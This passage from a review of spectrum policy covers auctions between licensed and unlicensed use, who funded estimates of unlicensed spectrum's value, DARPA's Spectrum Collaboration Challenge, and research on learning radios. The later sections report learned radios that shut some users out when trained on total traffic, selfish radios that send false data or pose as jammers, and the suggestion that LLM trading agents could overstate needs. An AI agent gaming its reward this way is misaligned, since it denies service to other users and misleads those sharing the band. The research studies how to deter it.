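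If Milgrom and colleagues are right about invention, a small loss from congestion today may be worth accepting for products that appear ten years later. But Nguyen and colleagues reply that licence holders innovate too, so only the extra innovation in open bands counts. The best-known examples are also limited as evidence, as Wi-Fi's history is, because they come from bands that had little value for long-range service.

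Milgrom and colleagues also say that unlicensed allocations may increase the government's auction revenue. Eilat explained in *More Unlicensed Mobile Spectrum Needed, Group Says* (2011) that bidders pay more when licences are scarce. This extra revenue isn't a benefit to consumers. The government would earn it by restricting supply, as a monopolist does, and it would come from phone companies that have less spectrum to serve their customers.

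Milgrom and colleagues argue that shared resources can work without private owners, citing Elinor Ostrom's Nobel-winning research on how communities manage fisheries, forests and pastures. Ostrom found that successful communities had clear rules suited to local conditions, gave most members a say, monitored use and enforced the rules. Unlicensed bands have clear rules, but these are usually national, and most users have no part in writing them. Monitoring is also difficult, as Faulhaber warned.

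### An auction between licensed and unlicensed use

The FCC decides how much spectrum to leave unlicensed after hearing from companies that have an incentive to exaggerate their needs. In *A Market-Based Approach to Establishing Licensing Rules*, Bykowsky, Olson and Sharkey (2008) proposed making those companies back their claims with money. Bykowsky and Sharkey worked for the FCC, but the paper didn't represent FCC policy.

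In the auction, some companies bid for exclusive licences and others bid to keep the same blocks of spectrum open to all. A price "clock" rises in steps, and each bidder states how many blocks it wants at the current price. The auctioneer adds the unlicensed bids together because an open block benefits everyone who wants it, but counts each licensed bid separately because only one company can use an exclusive licence.

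One of their examples has four blocks and eight bidders, and specifies how much each bidder would pay for a first and a second block.

| Bidders | Use they want | First block | Second block |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Licensed | 400 | 250 |
| B | Licensed | 300 | 200 |
| C and D | Unlicensed | 120 each | 80 each |
| E and F | Unlicensed | 60 each | 40 each |
| G and H | Unlicensed | 40 each | 20 each |
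| C to H together | Unlicensed | 440 | 280 |

If everyone bids honestly, the four highest bids are 440, 400, 300 and 280. A and B get one licence each and two blocks stay open, for a total value of 1,420. Each of the four blocks sells for 250, the highest losing bid, and the unlicensed bidders divide the cost of the open blocks in proportion to their bids. C pays about 68 for the first open block and 71 for the second, and gains about 60.

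C can do better by bidding nothing. The other unlicensed bidders still offer 320 for a first block, which is enough to win it. C then uses that block free and gains 120, even though the group loses the second block without C's bid. Economists call this free riding. If all six bidders do this, no block stays open, and the total value falls to 1,150.

Free riding isn't always the best choice, because a bidder that withdraws may cause the whole group to lose. Bidders also pay nothing if their side fails. Bykowsky and colleagues find equilibria in which zero, one or two blocks stay open. Keeping two open is efficient, but it requires at least one bidder to offer more than a block is worth to it, which is unlikely.

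Paid participants bid in 34 experimental auctions, knowing their own values but not those of others. One block stayed open in 28 experiments, two in four and none in two. On average the auction achieved 95 per cent of the possible value, which is less impressive than it sounds because an outcome with no open blocks would have achieved 80 to 82 per cent. The auction reliably kept the obvious first block open but usually failed to keep the second open.

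Bidding for unlicensed spectrum would be harder in a real auction than in the experiments, which had at most six unlicensed bidders, all of whom knew what an open block was worth to them. Werbach argued that real bidders can't know this, and Milgrom and colleagues add that future inventors and their customers can't organise themselves to bid. In July 2011, Republican members of a House committee circulated a draft bill to auction spectrum for unlicensed use, and the consumer group Public Knowledge called the idea unworkable.

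Bids for licences can also be too high, because an incumbent may pay to keep spectrum from a competitor. In the example with straight-line demand, the incumbent earns 0.167 if it holds both bands but only 0.074 if a rival gets the second, so it would pay up to 0.093 for the licence. The rival would earn 0.074 and so would lose the auction, although consumers and society would both be better off if it won. The incumbent would pay up to 0.125 to keep the band from becoming unlicensed, while newcomers that expect a price of zero in the open band would bid nothing.

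Bykowsky and colleagues recognise that a company may bid more for spectrum to exclude a competitor. They suggest limiting how much spectrum a company can hold or reducing its bid by the part that reflects this motive. A limit is easy to apply, but reducing bids would require the FCC to estimate each company's motives, the kind of estimate the auction was supposed to make unnecessary.

A later article by Bykowsky, Olson and Sharkey (2010), *Efficiency gains from using a market approach to spectrum management*, examines how to manage a band that is already open. It finds that giving everyone access when demand exceeds supply is inefficient, and that assigning users according to the bandwidth they need and the delay they can tolerate avoids much of the waste. Such assignment directly addresses the congestion in Nguyen and colleagues' model, but someone has to check what users say they need.

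### Who paid for the estimates

Recent estimates of the value of unlicensed spectrum are very large, and most come from organisations that want more of it. According to a study promoted by NCTA, the US cable industry's association, the FCC's opening of the 6 GHz band added $870 billion in economic value in 2023 and 2024, and unlicensed use of the 7 GHz band is expected to add at least $79.6 billion between 2025 and 2027. Cable companies deliver much of their internet service over Wi-Fi, so they benefit directly when the FCC opens more spectrum to unlicensed use.

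The 6 GHz figure is hard to believe as a measure of consumers' gain. It works out to roughly $3,300 a year for every American household, from one band, on top of the value of the older Wi-Fi bands. It is also nearly five times what the economist Raul Katz forecast for a longer period. Before the FCC opened the band, he estimated that unlicensed use of the 5.9 and 6 GHz bands would add $183 billion to the economy between 2020 and 2025. The industry coalition WifiForward released his study, according to TV Technology's *FCC Spectrum Plan Could Add $183B to Economy, Per WifiForward*. Use of the band may have grown faster than Katz expected, but a gap this large suggests that the results depend heavily on what analysts count.

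Katz's consulting firm, Telecom Advisory Services, has produced several of the other estimates. Wi-Fi Alliance's *Wi-Fi worldwide economic value has grown beyond expectations* (2024) presents one that the alliance commissioned, which values Wi-Fi at $4.3 trillion worldwide in 2024 and almost $5 trillion in 2025. The estimate covers Wi-Fi as a whole, so a regulator can't use it to determine what one more unlicensed band would add.

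Consumer surplus may be only a small part of the estimated value of unlicensed spectrum. The Dynamic Spectrum Alliance, which campaigns for shared access, commissioned *Assessing the economic value of Wi Fi India 2024 2034*. According to DCNN Magazine, the study values unlicensed use of the full 6 GHz band in India at about $4,030 billion up to 2034. Of this, $329 billion, or 8 per cent, is consumer surplus. Another $3,544 billion is the contribution to GDP, which measures production, not how much better off people are. Adding the two may also count some benefits twice.

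The newest figures, which measure adoption, come from a May 2026 ABI Research report cited in Citizens Against Government Waste's *New Report Emphasizes Importance of Unlicensed Spectrum*. According to ABI, the number of chipsets able to use 6 GHz rose from 200 million in 2020 to 1.1 billion in 2025. This is good evidence that manufacturers wanted the band, but a new phone contains such a chip whether or not its owner needs the extra spectrum.

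*The socioeconomic benefits of the 6 GHz band* (2022), from GSMA Intelligence, the research arm of the mobile operators' association, finds that the best division of the band depends on 5G adoption and on the speed and reach of fixed broadband. This conclusion is sensible regardless of who funded it. A household with a slow broadband line gains little from faster Wi-Fi, because the line still limits its internet speed.

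*Evaluating the economic benefits of spectrum sharing in Great Britain* (2025), a London Economics study for the British government, directly compares giving the upper 6 GHz band to Wi-Fi alone, to mobile networks alone, or to both, with mobile outdoors and Wi-Fi indoors. London Economics' partners simulated radio signals in five kinds of place, from a dense city to the countryside. The study finds that sharing would benefit both companies and consumers, and that Wi-Fi alone would not be the best use in any urban area in Britain. London Economics cautions that the national results rest on a small sample of places. Sharing also depends on walls to separate the two systems, so its benefits would be smaller where strong outdoor signals reach indoor routers.

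## What learning radios have done in contests and simulations

The radios in the earlier models follow strategies their designers wrote, such as water-filling or permanent punishment. A learning radio tries different actions and repeats those that earned the most reward. It might find a way to share the spectrum that no designer had thought of, or learn to take more than its fair share.

### The Spectrum Collaboration Challenge

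DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran the largest test of this idea from 2016 to 2019. Thirty teams from five countries entered its Spectrum Collaboration Challenge, which paid more than $17 million in prizes. *Overview of the Colosseum* (Coleman, McKeever and colleagues, 2019) describes the test facility, a room of 128 radios at Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory. The radios were real, but cables carried their signals to an emulator that imitated the effects of distance, movement and obstacles. DARPA could therefore place the radios in a virtual shopping area or wildfire and repeat the conditions for every team.

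Each team wrote the software for a network of radios without knowing how its rivals' networks worked. In the later matches, up to five networks of ten radios shared one band. One radio in each network, the gateway, also had a wired connection to the other gateways. The gateways used this connection to report, in a common language, where their radios were, how well their networks were doing, and which frequencies they would use and when.

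DARPA gave the teams no way to run matches without these messages, but one team, Zylinium, switched off the part of its software that acted on them. According to the team's final report, Embedded Intelligence Research's *Deep Learning Collaborative Radios* (2020), the networks as a group scored much higher when Zylinium's radios used the messages than when they relied on sensing alone. *SC2 CIL*, by Stojadinovic, de Figueiredo and colleagues, describes a simpler test in which pairs of radios chose at random among 32 channels. When several pairs announced the same channel, each transmitted with a probability of one divided by the number of pairs on that channel. Announcements raised throughput by about 5 per cent with 8 pairs and by more than 12 per cent with 40.

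These figures seem to be shares of the theoretical maximum, which makes the second gain larger than it looks. Without announcements, 40 pairs choosing at random would reach only about 29 per cent of the maximum, so a gain of 12 points would be an improvement of about two-fifths. The test also used the announcements poorly, because eight pairs with 32 channels could have avoided every collision by moving to free channels instead of taking turns on a crowded one.

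### A score that depended on rivals

A network earned points for delivering phone calls, video and files on time, and its score was calculated every second. Each network kept its own score only if every network in the match was above a set threshold. Otherwise, they all received the lowest score.

Suppose the threshold is 50, four networks score 80 and the fifth scores 30. All five receive 30. If the four give up some spectrum, so that they drop to 70 and the fifth rises to 55, each of the four receives 70. Each gains 40 points by giving up spectrum, whereas under ordinary scoring each would have lost 10.

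Embedded Intelligence Research, the company behind Zylinium, describes how closely its design followed this scoring rule. In one match, Zylinium's network normally used 7 of the 20 megahertz available, but expanded to 17 when the weakest network reached 75 per cent of the threshold. It retreated in steps when the weakest network fell back. If Zylinium's own network was the weakest, it immediately became as aggressive as possible.

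The incentive changed in the final round, which ranked the teams by their place in each match. According to Embedded Intelligence Research, a team that jammed everybody would at worst cause a draw, while a team that held back would drop in the ranking. The company blames Zylinium's third place mainly on realising too late how aggressive the other teams would be. John Shea, co-leader of the winning team, lists "channels to jam" among the settings its radios could adapt, but doesn't say whether they jammed anyone in the final. In *Dynamic Spectrum Sharing*, Shea concludes that the reward structure drives how radios share.

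Zylinium's changes in behaviour suggest that the scoring rule caused most of the cooperation, though we can't say exactly how much because nobody ran the contest without it. DARPA also required networks below the threshold to report their true scores, and checked announced spectrum use against actual transmissions, so in effect it was a strict regulator.

Real operators face no such rule. A phone company doesn't lose revenue when a rival's customers get poor service, and may gain some of those customers. A regulator could reduce an operator's permitted power whenever a neighbour's service fell below a minimum, but it would have to measure service in every network. An operator might also let its own service fall below the minimum so that the regulator would reduce its neighbours' power. Teams in the contest had no reason to do this, because the failing team received the low score too.

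The contest also made incumbents easier to protect than many real ones, because its simulated incumbents sent the radios reports of how much interference they were receiving. Television sets don't send such reports, and the Navy would not want its ships to send them. Zylinium's network used the reports to work out a radar's repeating pattern, which was six seconds long in one match, and transmitted only in the gaps. Five copies of the network could share a band with the radar this way, and all five reached the scoring threshold.

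### The comparison with fixed allocation

DARPA made its main comparison at the second preliminary event, in December 2018. Each team and the four other networks in its match first received a fixed 5 megahertz each, and DARPA then removed the boundaries (Hill, 2018, *Jammers, wildfires and malls*). To win a prize, a team had to beat its own earlier result while the four other networks also beat theirs. Six of the eight teams that reached this stage succeeded, and DARPA (2018) called it the first time that autonomous collaboration had outperformed the usual way of managing spectrum. AFCEA, an association for military communications, reports that the radios did 50 per cent better than human spectrum managers.

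Each team had five attempts, so a team with a one-in-five chance on each would succeed at least once 67 per cent of the time. The baseline, a fixed equal split of the spectrum, was also weak. A central coordinator that moved spectrum from quiet networks to busy ones could have beaten it too. The result is good evidence for dynamic spectrum access, but it doesn't show that radios manage it better than a coordinator would.

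According to Hill's *DARPA's Spectrum Collaboration Challenge*, DARPA's programme manager made larger claims after the final, saying that the radios fitted 3.5 times as many signals into the band as fixed or coarse sharing would and that they outperformed LTE. Hill doesn't explain how DARPA calculated the figure. Both claims come from DARPA, which designed and paid for the contest.

Ten teams reached the final, held in Los Angeles on October 23, 2019. One of its five scenarios, the "trash compactor", cut the available spectrum from 20 megahertz to 10 and then to 5. GatorWings, from the University of Florida, narrowly escaped elimination twice before winning the $2 million first prize by a single point. The runner-up, MarmotE, had led until the last five minutes, according to Vanderbilt University's *Vanderbilt team wins $1M in DARPA spectrum challenge finale* (2019). A one-point win is weak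 evidence that GatorWings had the best design.

### Why the winners stopped using machine learning

DARPA (2019) attributed GatorWings' success to reinforcement learning, a method in which software learns from rewards. But according to Shea, the learned system couldn't keep up when rival teams changed their strategies quickly in the last few weeks, so GatorWings switched to an expert system, a set of rules written by the team's engineers.

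In Bowyer, Greene and colleagues' *Reinforcement Learning for Mixed Cooperative/Competitive Dynamic Spectrum Access*, the learned part of the system decides only how much of each rival's spectrum to use. Conventional software then decides which data to send and when. The full problem was too large to learn because ten radios using 40 channels and ten time slots have about 90⁴⁰⁰ possible schedules.

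The learned system based each decision on five facts:

- its own score relative to the threshold
- the rival's reported score relative to the threshold
- whether the rival had the lowest score
- how much spectrum the rival was using
- how much of that spectrum the two networks already shared

The learned system's reward was the match score. In ten pairs of matches against the same rivals, the expert system did better in four, the learned system did better in one, and the two did about equally well in five. The networks' positions could differ between the two matches in a pair, which may explain some of the differences in results. Bowyer and colleagues suggest that the learned system sometimes used too many channels because heavy use had raised its score in matches where the networks were far apart.

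Learning seemed to help against misleading reports. In one match, two rivals that were scoring badly reported high scores. The expert system relied on these reports and tried to expand, while the learned system aimed for fewer channels. Both systems still scored very badly because neither could make the weak networks work.

Other teams also relied on conventional optimisation or written rules. The contest is therefore better evidence for radios that adapt and exchange information than for radios that learn.

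### How a radio learns to choose a channel

Multi-agent reinforcement learning trains several decision-makers that affect each other. *Deep Multi-User Reinforcement Learning for Distributed Dynamic Spectrum Access* (Naparstek and Cohen, 2017) was among the first papers to apply the modern form of this method, which uses neural networks, to channel sharing. In the paper's model, radios always have data to send. In each time slot, a radio either stays silent or transmits on one channel. If two radios choose the same channel, both packets are lost.

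A radio can't observe what the others do. Its only inputs are its own last action, the data rate of each channel and whether the receiver acknowledged its last packet. With two channels, these inputs are six numbers: three for the possible actions (silence, channel A or channel B), two for the data rates and one for the acknowledgement. A single acknowledgement reveals little, so the neural network has a memory that combines observations over time.

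The network estimates the total future reward from each possible action, and the radio usually picks an action with a high estimate. The basic method then corrects the estimate for the action it took:

new estimate = old estimate + learning rate × (reward + δ × best next estimate − old estimate)

Here δ is the discount factor. Suppose the estimated value of transmitting on channel A is 5. The radio transmits, receives a reward of 1 for a delivered packet, and estimates the value of its best next action at 6. With δ at 0.95 and a learning rate of 0.1, the new estimate is 5 + 0.1 × (1 + 5.7 − 5), or 5.17. Transmitting on A turned out slightly better than expected, so the radio becomes more likely to do it again.

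Naparstek and Cohen trained the network on a central computer for 10,000 rounds and then gave every radio a copy. From then on, the radios made their own decisions and exchanged no messages. In simulations with 3 to 11 radios in range of each other, they delivered packets in almost 80 per cent of slots.

The comparison was slotted Aloha, a simple protocol in which each of n radios transmits at random with probability 1/n. It succeeds in 44 per cent of slots with 3 radios and 39 per cent with 11. The learned radios did about twice as well, even though Aloha's radios were given the number of radios and the learned ones weren't. But Aloha is easy to beat. A protocol that listens before transmitting, as Wi-Fi does, would have been a harder test, and a perfect rota would use every slot.

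### Selfish and shared rewards

Naparstek and Cohen tried three rewards. The selfish reward counts only a radio's own delivered packets. The two shared rewards give every radio the same payoff, either the total number of packets delivered or the sum of the logarithms of each radio's packet count.

With more radios than channels, the selfish game has a very bad equilibrium. If ten radios share one channel and all of them transmit all the time, no data gets through, but no radio can gain by stopping. The trained radios avoided this because they all used the same policy, so training favours transmitting less often. If each of the ten transmits at random in a tenth of the slots, each succeeds in about 3.9 per cent of all slots.

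Common training works like a manufacturer programming all its routers alike. It steers radios away from the bad equilibrium but does not make the better outcome self-enforcing. If one owner made a radio transmit constantly while the other nine kept to the random policy, that radio would succeed in 39 per cent of slots and the others in none.

The most troubling result came from the shared reward for total packets, under which some radios often ended up transmitting all the time while the rest stayed silent. If three radios share a channel for 99 slots, the total is 99 whether each sends 33 packets or one sends them all, so including every radio does not raise the reward. Under the selfish reward, the radios shared unequally, but none was shut out. Under the logarithmic reward, they shared almost equally, because the sum of the logarithms falls without limit as any radio's packet count approaches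 zero.

The radios clearly learned to exclude some of their group, but they did not collude against a competitor, since the silent radios had the same training and reward as the others. This result matters most to an operator or regulator that judges a band by total traffic, because radios trained on that measure could leave some users with no service.

Learning is also less stable when several radios learn at once, because when one changes its behaviour, the others' past experience becomes a poor guide. For this reason, Naparstek and Cohen avoided storing and reusing old experience, as many learning systems do. In about 80 per cent of experiments, their radios reached a pattern in which none could do better without another doing worse, but there is no proof that they will always reach one. Training radios centrally helps, but competing companies in an open band have no common trainer.

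### Bandits and the selfish radio

Other research proves what learning radios can achieve when one of them is selfish. It starts from the multi-armed bandit problem, named after slot machines, in which a gambler must find the best machine by playing. In the multi-player version, the players are radios and the machines are channels of unknown quality. If two radios pick the same channel, both get nothing.

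Researchers measure performance by regret, the difference between the best possible total reward and the actual total. Suppose two radios share three channels that deliver 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3 packets per slot on average. The best total is 1.7 packets per slot, or 1,700 over 1,000 slots. If the radios deliver 1,650 packets, their regret is 50. Regret that grows only with the logarithm of time is very good, because the average loss per slot shrinks towards zero.

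*Selfish Robustness and Equilibria in Multi-Player Bandits* (Boursier and Perchet, 2020) shows that earlier algorithms with low regret were easy to exploit. A selfish radio could send false data to keep others off the best channel if radios shared their measurements, or settle early if the first radio to settle on a channel kept it. Some algorithms have radios leave a jammed channel, so a selfish radio could pose as a jammer and have the best channel mostly to itself.

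Their own algorithm removes these opportunities by making the radios take turns. It assumes that a radio can measure a channel's quality separately from whether its own packet got through. The radios first choose channels at random and use the collision rate to estimate how many of them there are:

number of radios = 1 + log(1 − collision rate) / log(1 − 1 / number of channels)

If radios choose among ten channels at random and each collides 19 per cent of the time, there are three radios. Each radio then picks numbers until it finds one that no other radio has, and that number becomes its rank. Finally, the radios rotate through the best channels in staggered order, occasionally testing others. Each radio gets the best channel equally often, so it has little to gain by changing its rank.

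Boursier and Perchet prove that total regret grows only logarithmically with the number of slots. They prove the same for the most that one selfish radio can gain by breaking the rules, even if it knows every channel's quality in advance. Extending the game from 1,000 slots to a million roughly doubles the limit on that gain. If the worst channel in the rotation is half as good as the best, a radio that sabotages another and makes it lose 100 packets must lose about 50 of its own, apart from a small allowance that also grows logarithmically.

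Whether cheating can be deterred depends on what the radios can observe. Boursier and Perchet prove that if a radio sees only whether its packet arrived, no algorithm can both make the average loss shrink to zero and remove the incentive to cheat. A channel that a selfish radio always occupies looks exactly like one that never works, so an algorithm that gives up on dead channels will also give up on the occupied one. If radios can detect collisions directly, they can punish cheats, much as in the repeated games described earlier.

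Other changes to the model weaken the guarantee. When the same channel is good for one radio and bad for another, selfish radios can't always reach the best total, so Boursier and Perchet use a less ambitious target. *A survey on multi-player bandits* (2022) reports a similar difficulty when colliding radios still get some data through, as real ones often do. The main result also assumes a fixed group of radios and channels whose average quality never changes.

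### Simulations and proposals from 2026

Recent simulations show that learning can greatly reduce collisions, though sometimes with a large loss of bandwidth. *Multi-Agent Spectrum Sharing* (2026) compares learning radars with a heuristic that only reacts to the signals around it. In a test with three agents between 2.59 and 2.69 GHz, one learning method had 94 per cent fewer collisions than the heuristic but used 55 per cent less bandwidth. Using less spectrum explains part of the improvement, but collisions per unit of bandwidth also fell by about 86 per cent.

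The learning radars' bandwidth and centre frequency hardly changed during the test. They seem to have learned something close to a fixed division of the band, which learning was supposed to improve on. That may well be the best choice for three radars with steady needs. The collision rate varied widely, with a standard deviation more than twice the average, so some results were much worse than the average.

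Learning seems to help more when an incumbent's traffic is heavy and irregular. When most channels are free, even a crude method will usually find one. *Channel-Token Attention for Reliable Dynamic Spectrum Access under Bursty Primary-User Traffic* (2026) reports that a learned method beat a greedy one in all five training runs, and that its advantage grew as the incumbent became busier.

Engineers have also used the contest's facility, now at Northeastern University, to test learned spectrum sharing on real radio hardware. *Colosseum* (2024) describes one experiment in which a mobile network cleared part of the 3.5 GHz band when a radar appeared, and another in which a detector learned to recognise when Wi-Fi and mobile users were sharing frequencies. Because the facility is an emulator, mistakes there don't harm real incumbents, but tests can include only the obstacles and devices that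 its designers thought of.

Some researchers now propose giving these decisions to large language models, the technology behind chatbots. *Embodied Intelligent Spectrum Management* (2026) proposes software agents that sense the band, reason about what users need and coordinate access. *BLAST* (2026) proposes that such agents trade spectrum using a blockchain, a shared record that no single trader controls.

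Agents like these could answer part of Benkler's objection to spectrum markets by making it cheaper to find a spectrum owner and agree on a price. They would suit leases of minutes or hours better than uses lasting 10 milliseconds, because a large model may take longer than that to produce an offer. Other obstacles to bargaining would remain, since an agent could still overstate its owner's needs or hold out for a higher price, and might do both more skilfully than a person.

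### Certifying a radio that learns

A regulator can read a written rule such as Zylinium's, which made its network retreat when the weakest team fell below 75 per cent of the threshold. A learned policy is much harder to check. Even GatorWings' simplified version distinguished 80,000 situations with 20 possible actions in each, or 1.6 million estimates for every rival. A neural network filled in the estimates for situations the radio had never encountered. An inspector could look up what the radio would do in any one situation, but not how a match would unfold, because that also depends on the other networks.

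Laboratory tests can't easily fill this gap. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a radio causes serious interference in fewer than one case in 1,000, a laboratory would need about 3,000 independent tests without a failure. DARPA's 2018 event had roughly 400 matches. The tests would also have to include the other radios it will share spectrum with after it goes on sale. Those radios may change, and GatorWings' learned system fell behind when its rivals changed within weeks.

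Regulators could allow only policies that stop learning before sale, so that the radios people buy use the same policy the regulators tested. But a frozen policy can't adapt when neighbouring radios change, which is much of the reason for using learning. Alternatively, regulators could let the policy keep learning and certify a simpler layer around it that limits the radio's power and frequencies and stops it transmitting when ordered, as in Woyach's spectrum jails. That layer would protect incumbents better than it would protect equal users of an open band, where a radio can stay within its power limit and still take most of the airtime.

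Boursier and Perchet's algorithm suggests a third possibility, certifying the learning method itself. Its guarantee covers every strategy a selfish rival might use, so a laboratory would only need to check that the radio runs the algorithm correctly and that the band fits the algorithm's assumptions. The deep-learning methods have no comparable guarantee. Shea lists certification, enforcement of sharing rules and robustness to new situations among the problems that remained after the contest.
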